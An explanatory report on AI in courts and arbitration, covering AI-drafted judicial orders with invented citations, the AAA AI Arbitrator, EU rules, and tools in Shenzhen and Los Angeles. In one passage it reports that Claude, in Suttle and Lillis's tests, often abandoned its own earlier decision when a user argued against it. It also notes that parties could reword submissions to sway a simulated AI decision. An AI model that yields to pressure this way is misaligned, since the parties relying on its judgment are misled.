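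In October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them, both judges explained what had happened. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that someone had released an early draft by mistake before the usual checks. According to FedScoop, both orders were issued without review.

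Neals's chambers already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but only by word of mouth, and he has since put the policy in writing. His final opinion in the securities case includes a footnote saying that the court had inadvertently issued a "preliminary draft". Neals quotes this footnote in his letter as evidence of candour, but it doesn't mention AI, so a litigant who read only the court's documents wouldn't have learned that ChatGPT had been used.

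In both cases the opposing lawyers caught the errors within weeks, without an appeal. They could because a lawyer knows who her client's opponents are and can look up a quotation. Someone without a lawyer might have assumed that a federal judge's quotations were real.

### What a party could prove if the citations were real

Jeanniot's award would probably have survived if he had used a tool that checked its citations against a legal database. The tool would have made the award more reliable, but it would also have removed the evidence of how he produced it. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied on AI too heavily if there were no glaring errors.

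An attempt to do so failed in California. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, had brought an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the online game store Steam, over the prices he had paid. He lost in January 2025. His lawyer's petition to annul the award, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, offers several pieces of evidence that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had used AI:

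- Saydah said during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club.
- He wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos, and issued an award of 29 pages 15 days after the last brief, following ten days of hearings.
- The award contained uncited statements about the games industry that nobody had put in evidence.
- A law clerk showed ChatGPT a paragraph of the award, and it answered that the paragraph was probably AI-generated.

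None of this is strong evidence that Saydah relied on AI. Many people use ChatGPT for a club newsletter but not for work, and a tired arbitrator with a flight to catch may simply write fast. The uncited statements are more troubling, because LaPaglia never had a chance to answer them, but Saydah could have read them on a website or remembered them. The petition calls one of them an AI error, claiming that the children's gaming platform Roblox has no horror content, but Roblox does host popular horror games.

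ChatGPT's opinion is the weakest evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes Valve's reply, in which Valve noted that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration counsel for submitting citations invented by AI. LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that doesn't contain it.

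Even a purpose-built detector might not be enough to prove that AI wrote an award. Suppose AI writes one award in ten, and a detector flags 80% of those awards but also 10% of the ones that humans write. Among 1,000 awards, it would flag 80 written by AI and 90 written by humans. A flagged award would then have a 47% chance of being AI-written, just short of the "more likely than not" standard in civil court. Human arbitrators hardly ever invent five authorities in one award, so Sheehan didn't need an expert witness to conclude that AI had been involved.

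Proving that AI wrote an arbitration award would not show who decided the case, because arbitrators who used AI in different ways could issue the same award, word for word. One might decide the case and have a model write up the decision. Another might ask the model who should win, read its answer carefully and agree. A third might sign whatever the model produced.

The best evidence would be the instructions the arbitrator typed, the drafts, or testimony from somebody in the office. A losing party can seldom get any of it, since courts generally don't let litigants question judges or arbitrators about their deliberations. Sheehan cited the secrecy of deliberations as a reason to forbid delegation, but that secrecy also makes delegation hard to discover. The two federal judges gave an explanation only after a senator wrote to them, and most litigants can't count on that kind of help.

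LaPaglia's accusation never got a ruling. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction. A federal court can hear a dispute of this kind between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and LaPaglia was challenging an award of zero. If the bakery lost a $40,000 arbitration, it would have the same problem and would normally have to go to state court. Valve told the judge that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), which tracks coverage of the case, lists nothing after the dismissal, so the award apparently stands.

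In this respect, an AI judge that a court uses openly would be easier to challenge than a human judge who uses AI secretly. The bakery's lawyer would know a model was involved, could ask which one, and could cite the Houston case to support her request to test it. If a human judge had merely signed a model's draft, the lawyer wouldn't know there was anything to test.

### What an appeal can correct

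Suppose the oven case comes down to the owner's word against the salesman's, with no email or delivery note. After the trial, the judge gives the transcript to a language model, skims its draft opinion and signs it. The opinion describes the testimony accurately, cites real warranty cases and finds the salesman more credible.

If the model got the law of warranty wrong, the bakery can win on appeal, no matter who wrote the mistake. The finding about the salesman is much harder to overturn, because appeals courts defer to a judge who saw the witnesses. The judge in this case did see them, but the finding about whom to believe came from a model that had only the transcript, so the appeals court would be deferring to a finding that wasn't based on seeing the witnesses.

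American law already tolerates something similar. In *Anderson*, the sex discrimination case about the city recreation director, the trial judge asked the winning side's lawyer to draft proposed findings. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but said the findings are still the court's own and get the usual deference. However, the judge had announced his decision before asking for the draft, and he let the city respond to it, whereas the bakery can't respond to a draft it doesn't know about.

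Proof that a model had made the decision might not help on appeal either. Sheehan suggested, without deciding the question, that a higher court that can review the law or the facts might uphold a decision that contains no error despite a breach of procedure. If he is right, such proof could get a party a new arbitrator after an arbitration but nothing after a trial, even though a court normally gives the losing party more protection than arbitration does.

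| Fault in the oven decision | Appeal after a bench trial | Challenge to an arbitration award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It misreads the law of warranty | The appeals court decides the point afresh | The award normally stands |
| It relies on cases that don't exist | The appeals court corrects the law but may uphold the result | A Quebec court may annul the award if the cases were central |
| It believes the wrong witness, and no document contradicts him | The finding almost always stands | The award normally stands |
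| A model chose the winner, and nobody admits it | The record contains no sign of it | The loser can't prove a breach of procedure |

A worried party could ask the judge to announce her findings aloud at the end of the trial, which Rule 52 permits. If she explains on the spot why she believes the salesman, she has at least formed a view of him. Her explanation would probably be rougher than a model's draft and might give the bakery more to attack on appeal.

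## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs arbitrations for a fee, opened a system it calls the AI Arbitrator. Both parties know from the start that AI will write the first draft of the award, which makes its involvement easier to challenge than if nobody disclosed it. A human signs every award, so the system produces AI-assisted decisions if the human does some of the deciding. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could settle from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

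### From filing to signed award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the arbitrator's. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.

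Each side then submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the claimant can reply. Witnesses can give statements in writing, but they don't testify live. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the public page for the system, describes what happens next:

1. The AI summarises each party's claims, exhibits and authorities, and that party confirms or corrects the summary.
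2. The AI summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline. Both parties can comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
3. The AI prepares a fuller summary of the key issues, which the arbitrator edits.
4. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs.

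The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the arbitrator may fix clerical or calculation errors but may not reconsider the decision.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, so the parties lose the say they normally have in choosing an arbitrator. But the association will replace an arbitrator if a party objects on a ground such as bias.

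### Past awards and multiple agents

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

The AI arbitrator may not have been "trained" in the strict sense. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that it runs on OpenAI's models. Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association, said in the association's podcast *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, recorded shortly before the launch, that her staff had turned past awards into a handbook for the AI. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Some of what guides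 the system is therefore ordinary text. If the association published the handbook, a party's lawyer could read it and dispute what it says.

The system divides the work among agents with narrow tasks. Some identify the claims and match the evidence to them, others reason about the issues, and others draft the award. In the podcast, McCormack said there were up to 80 agents. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview from February 2026, she said there were about 20, or more in a complicated dispute. She may have been counting different things.

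Mistakes can carry forward in this design. If the first agents miss a claim, the later ones may never analyze it. The parties check the summaries at about the right moment to prevent this.

### McCormack's case for the system

McCormack was chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court before she ran the association. She told The Verge that she used to review 2,000 applications a year, and that in many of them the lower appeals court had not ruled on one of the issues. The losing party couldn't tell whether the judges had rejected its argument or overlooked it. The AI arbitrator summarizes each party's case and lets that party confirm or correct the summary. McCormack argues that people accept bad news more readily if they feel heard, and that courts lack the resources to do this for everyone.

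She is probably right that it helps. In the John Smith surveys, a hearing before an algorithm raised fairness ratings a little, even though John never learned what the algorithm had understood. But a decision-maker can restate an argument accurately and still give it no weight, and people resent being consulted when their input makes no difference.

Her other argument is that many people now get no decision at all. She says 92% of Americans can't afford help with their legal problems, and that even large construction companies drop small claims because pursuing them isn't worth the time. When people object that AI makes mistakes, she asks, "As opposed to what?" Even if the true percentage is much lower, her question is fair, because someone who would otherwise give up isn't choosing between the AI arbitrator and a two-day trial before a careful judge.

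The association says the system costs 35–45% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. If the $2,500 fee reflects a 45% saving, the ordinary fee would be about $4,500. Suppose a builder without a lawyer has a 70% chance of winning $6,000. His claim is worth $4,200 on average, which justifies paying a $2,500 fee but not a $4,500 one, unless he expects to recover the fee. The difference hardly matters for the bakery's $40,000 claim, where the lawyer's bill is probably the bigger obstacle.

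The association claims a time saving of 20–25%. I would treat both figures as estimates, because the association published them before the system had produced an award, and Akin Gump attributes them to trials. The association has also projected that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the saving it claims elsewhere.

The deadlines in the rules don't fit that projection very well either. The other side has ten business days to respond to the filing, each of the three rounds of submissions can take another ten, and the award can take five more. That adds up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the time for comments on the summaries. A case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early. Most of the time is for the parties to write their submissions, and a faster arbitrator wouldn't shorten that.

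### Few cases so far

In February 2026, three months after its launch, the system had one case. By March, it had still not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must agree to use it. For comparison, the American Arbitration Association's *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* counts 580,000 cases filed with the association in 2025. The system has since opened to commercial disputes, but it is unclear how many cases it had decided by late 2026.

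The slow start is not surprising, because hardly any existing contract mentions the AI arbitrator. Also, once a dispute has begun, a party that owes money may not want a quick decision. McCormack made this point about insurers that are in no hurry to pay hospitals.

Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reported that the association's CEO would step down on 2 October 2026 and that the chief development officer would lead in the interim. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that she would join Clio, a legal AI company, as general manager of its judiciary business. It is not yet clear whether her departure changed the association's plans for the AI arbitrator.

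Shortly before she left, the association published *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it more than those who don't. Using AI may create trust, as the title implies and Volokh would expect, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

### What the bakery could contest

Now that the system takes commercial disputes, the bakery and the oven seller could use it. They could submit the same evidence as in the bench trial, but all on paper: the salesman's statement about the manual, the delivery note that contradicts it, and his email about the owner's seven-day week.

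In its first summary, the AI writes that the bakery claims the oven was defective. The owner corrects this, because she claims the salesman promised the oven could run all week. The summary also uses the delivery note only as proof of the delivery date, so she adds that the note contradicts the salesman. A busy judge could have made both mistakes, and she would have found out about them from the judgment, if at all.

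The AI then analyses the issues and concludes that the email was ordinary sales talk, too vague to be a promise. The owner has a good answer, because the email refers to her own working week, which she and the salesman had discussed the day before. But she never sees the analysis, so if the arbitrator agrees with it, she first learns of the point from the signed award, when it is too late to reply.

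| Document | Does the bakery see it before the award? | Can the bakery respond? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of its own claims and evidence | Yes | Yes, by correcting it |
| Summary of the whole case | Yes | Yes, by commenting to the arbitrator |
| AI's analysis of the key issues | No | No |
| AI's draft award | No | No |
| Signed award | No | Clerical errors only, or a court challenge on narrow grounds |

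The owner can therefore check whether the system understood her but not whether it was convinced. As Lord Bingham remarked, it is difficult to argue without knowing what troubles the decision-maker. McCormack says the parties can bring in the human arbitrator whenever they want. That might help, but they would have to guess what to ask about.

The association could fix most of this by showing both parties the draft and giving them a week to comment. The comments should go to the human arbitrator, because in Suttle and Lillis's tests Claude often abandoned its own earlier decision when a user argued against it. The losing side would no doubt dispute everything, and the arbitrator would need more time, but I think the extra week is justified for a party with no real appeal.

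The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) announced another way for a party to get a rough preview, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one party's submissions. The owner could use it to discover the objection about sales talk before filing. The seller could also keep rewording its statement until the simulated result improved, which is the kind of rehearsal that worried Volokh. How much this matters depends on the price and on how easily wording sways the system. McCormack said in February that a law professor, John Choi, had compared the system with a human baseline and that the results were excellent, though Choi had not yet released his paper. Accuracy and persuadability are different, so the association should have someone measure both.

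### Does the human arbitrator still decide?

The rules and the website describe the AI's role differently. Under the rules, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision". According to the website, the AI "acts mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool" and a human always decides the outcome. The rules' description seems more accurate, because the AI drafts an award that names a winner and can set damages, which is more than summarizing.

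Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of what the software produces. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Anchoring could have a similar effect, as in the experiment where magistrate judges awarded 29% less after ruling on a $75,000 threshold. Nobody had suggested to those judges that $75,000 was the right amount, whereas a draft award recommends an amount and gives reasons for it. An arbitrator who would have awarded the bakery $25,000 unaided might read a draft that awards $15,000, settle on $20,000, and believe she had corrected the draft.

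That experiment didn't involve AI, and a good draft ought to influence the arbitrator. Accuracy depends on whether she corrects the bad drafts without spoiling the good ones. Suppose the AI names the wrong winner in 100 of 1,000 drafts. An independent-minded arbitrator reverses 50 of those but also reverses 45 of the 900 correct ones, so 905 awards are right. A more deferential arbitrator reverses only 20 of the wrong drafts and none of the correct ones, so 920 are right. She changes the winner in just 2% of cases and seems to approve whatever the AI writes, but more of her awards are right. This could happen in practice, since the probation officers whom Huq discusses made a tool's predictions worse by overriding it.

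More human intervention is therefore not necessarily better for a party who mainly wants the right result. But a party who agreed to the process because a person would decide can legitimately complain about the second arbitrator if she reached her 2% by barely reading the file.

The $2,500 fee leaves the human arbitrator little time to read the case file. Suppose she receives $1,500 of the fee and charges $400 an hour. That pays for less than four hours, and reading a 300-page file once at a page a minute takes five. She would have to rely on the AI's summaries, at least for the exhibits. The promised savings presumably depend on this, because an arbitrator who works through the whole case herself costs about as much as she did before.

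The design does give the human arbitrator some influence over the AI's work. She edits the list of issues before the AI analyses them, and she can object to the analysis before a draft exists. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* adds that arbitrators are trained to review AI-generated analyses. As a further safeguard, the association could have her write down who she thinks should win, and how much, before she sees any of the AI's analysis. It could then publish how often arbitrators' first views differed from the AI's drafts and which prevailed. It could also plant mistakes in mock cases and count how many of the mistakes arbitrators catch.

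An individual party can learn little about how her own case was decided. She can't see the draft, so she can't compare it with the signed award, and under the rules the parties may not call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. She can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential.

### Consent and standard contracts

The Quebec court annulled Jeanniot's award because the parties had chosen him and had not agreed to let anyone else decide. Parties who use the AI arbitrator have agreed to a preliminary decision by AI, so that objection mostly doesn't apply. Akin Gump warns that a foreign court could still refuse to enforce the award because arbitrators didn't really make it or because it conflicts with local public policy.

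Consent is most convincing when two businesses choose the system after a dispute has arisen. Both know what the case is about and could have had an ordinary arbitrator, so their agreement is some evidence that both expect to benefit. A clause signed years earlier is weaker evidence. The rules that apply are those in force when somebody files the case, and they may have changed since the parties signed. McCormack said before the launch that if users wanted the association to "unplug the human", it could consider how. A bakery that accepted an AI clause in 2026 because a person would review the draft might find in 2029 that the review had become optional.

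A standard consumer contract would weaken consent further. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects the system to expand eventually into consumer and employment law. Suppose the online shop that sold John Smith his camera puts the AI arbitrator in its terms of sale. He can't negotiate the clause and probably doesn't read it. The shop may have hundreds of similar disputes, so it can learn which submissions work, while he will use the system once. The current fee equals the $2,500 price of his camera, so a consumer version would need to charge much less or make the shop pay.

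McCormack defends ordinary consumer arbitration by arguing that the association checks companies' clauses against its due-process standards, and that people are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration than in court. The checks could continue with an AI arbitrator, although the association earns its fees from the arbitrations those clauses produce. The second argument doesn't apply to an AI arbitrator that decides on documents, because it holds no hearings.

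Still, a buyer whose only alternative is to drop the claim may be better off with the AI arbitrator. A fairer clause would let the buyer choose between the AI and an ordinary arbitrator after a dispute arises, at the same cost to him, and bind the shop to his choice. The shop could reasonably object that buyers with bad cases would pick whichever decision-maker makes more mistakes, which follows from the arithmetic of Karnow's two doors. On claims of this size, that is probably a smaller burden for the shop than a process John never chose would be for him.

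## Court rules and proposals in the European Union, India, Shenzhen and Los Angeles

Two businesses can agree to let AI draft an arbitration award, but a defendant in court usually hasn't agreed to anything, so legislatures and courts have to decide how much of a judge's work AI may do. The European Union has passed laws on this, and courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have given their judges a language model. A judge in India has proposed AI courts for some cases, and a court in Los Angeles has helped researchers build a tool for checking debt claims. None of these places is known to have an AI judge that decides disputed civil cases.

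### Which court tools the AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies AI systems by risk. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, as well as systems that do similar work in arbitration or mediation. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers and users have duties such as keeping records, testing accuracy and arranging human oversight. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role.

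The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform only "a narrow procedural task", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of tools that are exempt and tools that are not. The table applies these examples to the oven case.

| What the tool does | High-risk? |
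| --- | --- |
| Drafts the judgment or the reasoning in it | Yes |
| Reads the facts and suggests how warranty precedents apply to them | Yes |
| Transcribes the salesman's testimony | No |
| Builds a timeline from the exhibits | No |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | No, exempt |
| Compares the judge's draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | No, exempt |

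The timeline's classification is doubtful. The Commission treats a timeline as organising evidence without evaluating it, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to the software that made it. But the bakery's best point depends on when the manual arrived, and the bakery could lose the case if the timeline left out the delivery note. By contrast, the tool in the last row could only help a losing party whose evidence the judge had overlooked.

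The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But a recital explains a law and guides its interpretation, and can't create a duty by itself. The binding text refers to systems that assist a court. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), then Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, said in a speech at Durham University that it would be surprising if that text did not also cover systems that make the decision.

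The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, after delays to the technical standards. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties apply to it.

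### The explanation owed for an automated decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- The person explicitly consents.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

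Because of the last exception, the GDPR wouldn't by itself stop a country from creating an AI judge by statute. Under the other two, a person can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The right in Article 22 belongs only to human beings, so the bakery can't rely on it if it is a company.

Article 22 might also not apply when a judge signs an AI draft, because the decision is no longer solely automated. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023), which held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an AI draft that a judge nearly always signs might count as the decision, but it is unclear whether a court would extend the rule that far.

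In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person can find out about an automated credit score. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

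The Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, the customer's value on each factor, and a year of scores for comparison. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is intelligible enough. The Austrian court could decide that it is enough for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

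If she learned that she would have passed had she lived in another district, she would know that her address had counted against her and could argue that it shouldn't have. The bakery's lawyer gets the same kind of information by deleting the bankruptcy from the file and running the AI judge again, and either of them would learn less from a formula.

The ruling also requires something close to faithfulness. The woman already had an explanation, but it didn't fit the result. The court said the company must account for the difference, because people can't properly contest a decision without understanding what led to it. A plausible opinion that left out the bankruptcy would not meet this requirement.

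Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle to disclosure than they were in the Houston teachers' case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person being scored may see. The ruling concerns credit scores and doesn't address what a court would owe a litigant if it used an AI judge.

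### Whether Article 6 requires a human judge

A stronger objection to AI judges in Europe rests on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles everyone to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, Farooqui argues on three main grounds that this implies a human judge.

Farooqui's first argument is about independence. It draws on *Why a Human Court?*, a 2023 essay by Marcin Górski, which holds that an algorithm remains a tool of whoever programs it and has no conscience of its own. The second is that a court must genuinely consider what the parties say, which Farooqui doubts a machine can do. The third, about dignity, draws on *AI in the Courtroom*, where Lefley argues that the Convention should protect people from dehumanisation. Farooqui concludes from this work that being heard by a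 person has value in itself.

Vos reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. He thinks an AI system is "probably not" an independent or impartial tribunal, but sees arguments on both sides. He considers the main difference to be that machines can't feel empathy or show mercy. He also stresses that courts are the last resort. Someone who dislikes an automated decision about her pension can go to a judge, but she can't appeal the final judge's decision to anyone else.

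Farooqui concedes that Article 6 never says the judge must be human, and that European courts haven't faced the question. The article's drafters in 1950 assumed human judges because there was no other kind, but that doesn't mean they decided to require them.

Independence may be the weakest ground for preferring a human judge. Human judges are also products of their upbringing and education, as Vos admits, and the state appoints and pays them. A party needs a judge whom nobody with a stake in the case can influence. A court using AI could arguably offer that if it owned its model, fixed the version and published its instructions, but it could not if it rented the model from a company with cases pending before it.

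Vos also values the "idiosyncratic" nature of human judging, but this is an odd quality to want in an impartial tribunal. The American asylum judges were idiosyncratic, and their grant rates differed widely.

The objection that an algorithmic judge doesn't consider what the parties say was stronger before language models. Suttle and Lillis found that better, or at least more persuasive, arguments change what models decide. Farooqui also objects that an algorithmic judge couldn't explain itself in ordinary language. A language model can do that easily, but its explanation may be false.

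The European Court of Human Rights also tends to avoid fixed rules about fairness. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, whether a trial is fair depends on the circumstances and on the proceedings as a whole. An AI decision on a small claim might be fair if the loser could have a human judge rehear the case, even if a final AI decision about child custody would not be. Vos has long suggested that injured people might prefer to have an AI system set their damages now rather than wait two years for a human judge to set much the same figure, especially if they could appeal to a human.

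Farooqui's right would also permit more use of AI than its name suggests. It requires human judges to make "or superintend" final decisions, so a judge who approves the AI's drafts might satisfy it. Farooqui says the human must be able to question and override the software, but Vos doubts that courts will pay for this. Most of the saving disappears if humans have to check the AI's advice in every case.

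### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) that there had never been a project "or even an ambition" to develop a "robot judge" for small claims. *Wired* had reported that the ministry asked the country's chief data officer to design one, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the report. The ministry called the *Wired* article misleading.

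The ministry's actual plans were more modest. It thought Estonia could fully automate a simple procedure in which a creditor asks for a payment order. One department of one courthouse handles all of these requests, which make up about half of the country's civil cases, and court officials already used software to generate and send the documents. The ministry was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from judgments.

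The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI systems include software that drafts payment orders, even where nobody disputes the debt. Automated payment orders affect far more people than an experimental robot judge would, but they attract less attention because they are uncontested.

### Divorces by consent in India

On 21 November 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Indian Supreme Court cited the Indian courts' backlog of more than 50 million cases when he proposed AI courts, open day and night, for couples who both want a divorce. In *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*, Roy (2026) quotes him calling these cases "completely non-adjudicatory exercises" that waste judges' time.

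He is right that neither spouse needs to persuade anyone that the marriage should end, but someone still has to find out whether both want it to. A wife whose husband stood over her while she clicked "agree" would look the same in the file as a willing one. A judge who sees the couple for five minutes may also miss the pressure, but she can ask the husband to leave the room. An AI court would need some equivalent, such as a separate call with each spouse and a human to take over if either hesitates.

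Bagchi would also remove humans from decisions about which cases get an early hearing. Software would weigh a case's age, the backlog and other considerations, such as whether the case involves women. These decisions are harder to defend as routine, because someone who asks for an early hearing usually says that her case is unlike the others in the queue, perhaps because she is dying or about to lose her house. Karnow's worry that an algorithm won't count what makes a case peculiar applies to her. Although the decision is legally minor, it may matter more to her than the judgment because 50 million cases are waiting.

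For some disputed cases, including commercial claims for money, he made a less drastic proposal, in which AI would predict the verdict, the judge would have the prediction before the lawyers spoke, and "the argument [would] start from there".

### How Shenzhen's judges use a language model

Shenzhen's courts have gone further than any of these proposals in practice, though not in principle. Their AI system has been running since 28 June 2024. Liu Zhuang, a University of Hong Kong law professor who has studied the system from early on, describes it in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

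The courts developed the system with an AI company and assigned 11 judges to the project full-time. The developers took a leading Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, published judgments and legal scholarship. At first it handled only civil and commercial cases, but it now covers criminal and administrative ones too. It does three main things:

1. Before the hearing, it reads the complaint, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies what the parties dispute.
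2. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing.
3. After the judge has reached a provisional decision, it drafts the reasons for it. The judge then revises the draft.

In 2026 the courts added an agent that uses the case file to answer the judge's questions. They report that the system has assisted in more than 600,000 cases, though this figure doesn't show how much the system did in each. The Supreme People's Court has built it into a national platform, which 23 courts are testing before a general launch.

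The suggested questions could help the bakery, because an inexperienced judge might not think to ask the salesman about his email. Liu says the courts consider this function most useful for junior judges.

Having AI draft the reasons for a decision is more troubling. In the American Arbitration Association's process, the software drafts the award before the human arbitrator approves it. In Shenzhen the judge decides first, which should protect her from simply adopting the software's answer, but the model then has to justify a decision it didn't make. Unless she tells it why she believed a witness, it can only supply reasons that would support believing him, so even a well-argued judgment may omit what convinced her.

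Liu worries about a related effect that he and other researchers call an "echo of bias". The model always returns a tidy argument for whatever the judge first thought, so it may entrench the judge's mistakes, though he says there isn't yet enough evidence that this happens. In the Quebec case, Justice Sheehan valued having to justify a decision because judges sometimes discover an error only when they try to do so. Judges lose that warning if a model can justify any conclusion for them. One remedy would be to have the model also draft the best reasons for the opposite result, and make the judge read both.

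Under a 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, AI may not replace judges however advanced it becomes, and its output is only for reference. The judge alone is responsible for the decision, and Chinese judges remain answerable for the quality of their cases for life, which gives them a personal reason to check the draft. Liu expects the three-step division of labour to last at least ten years, partly because he thinks AI can't yet judge facts. Even if that changes, he expects the rule that judges are responsible for decisions to keep AI in an assisting role.

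Having someone responsible for a judgment helps the losing party less if that party can't find the mistake in it. Liu wants Chinese courts to publish every judgment so that the public can check them. The courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, and the number had risen to about 11 million by 2025.

Some Shenzhen judges who handle small-loan cases find the system of little use, because these cases need hardly any legal reasoning. Someone still has to read the documents in such cases, and a project in Los Angeles focuses on that task.

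### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A plaintiff can win a default judgment when the defendant never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt collection cases. Many come from companies that buy old debts cheaply and sue for the full amount. Defendants respond in 6% of the court's debt cases.

California law therefore makes the court check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the company proved that it owns the debt. Court lawyers have about four minutes for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least three students checked each case, and each check took 14 minutes on average.

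In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old. In 10% it should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the company should first have corrected its papers. If the sample is typical, the 4% rate implies 1,200 wrongful judgments a year out of 30,000, though with only 188 cases the true number could be from about 600 to 2,400.

The researchers then built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model first picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Ordinary software searches the file for them and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model assesses whether the company has met the requirement and links to the highlighted passages. The explanation gives the reviewer something she can verify in a few seconds. It isn't meant to reveal how the model reached its answer, which would be less useful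 here.

To test it, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched what most of the earlier student reviewers had said.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
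| Caught requests the court should refuse | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Caught requests for too much money | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Students with the assistant were also about 26% faster on each requirement. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, which the paper also expresses as a 6.0% gain, and made nearly 50% fewer errors on average. The improvement in accuracy came mostly from requirements that involve searching many pages for a date, an address or a balance.

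The gain was smaller in the most important cases, the requests that the court should have refused outright, where the assistant helped students catch only one more. The court itself granted every request in a random sample of more than 90, although six had defects of this kind. The students without AI had an explicit checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court. The checklist and extra time may have helped absent defendants more than the software did. But the court lacks time, and a tool that saves a quarter of it could allow some of the extra checking.

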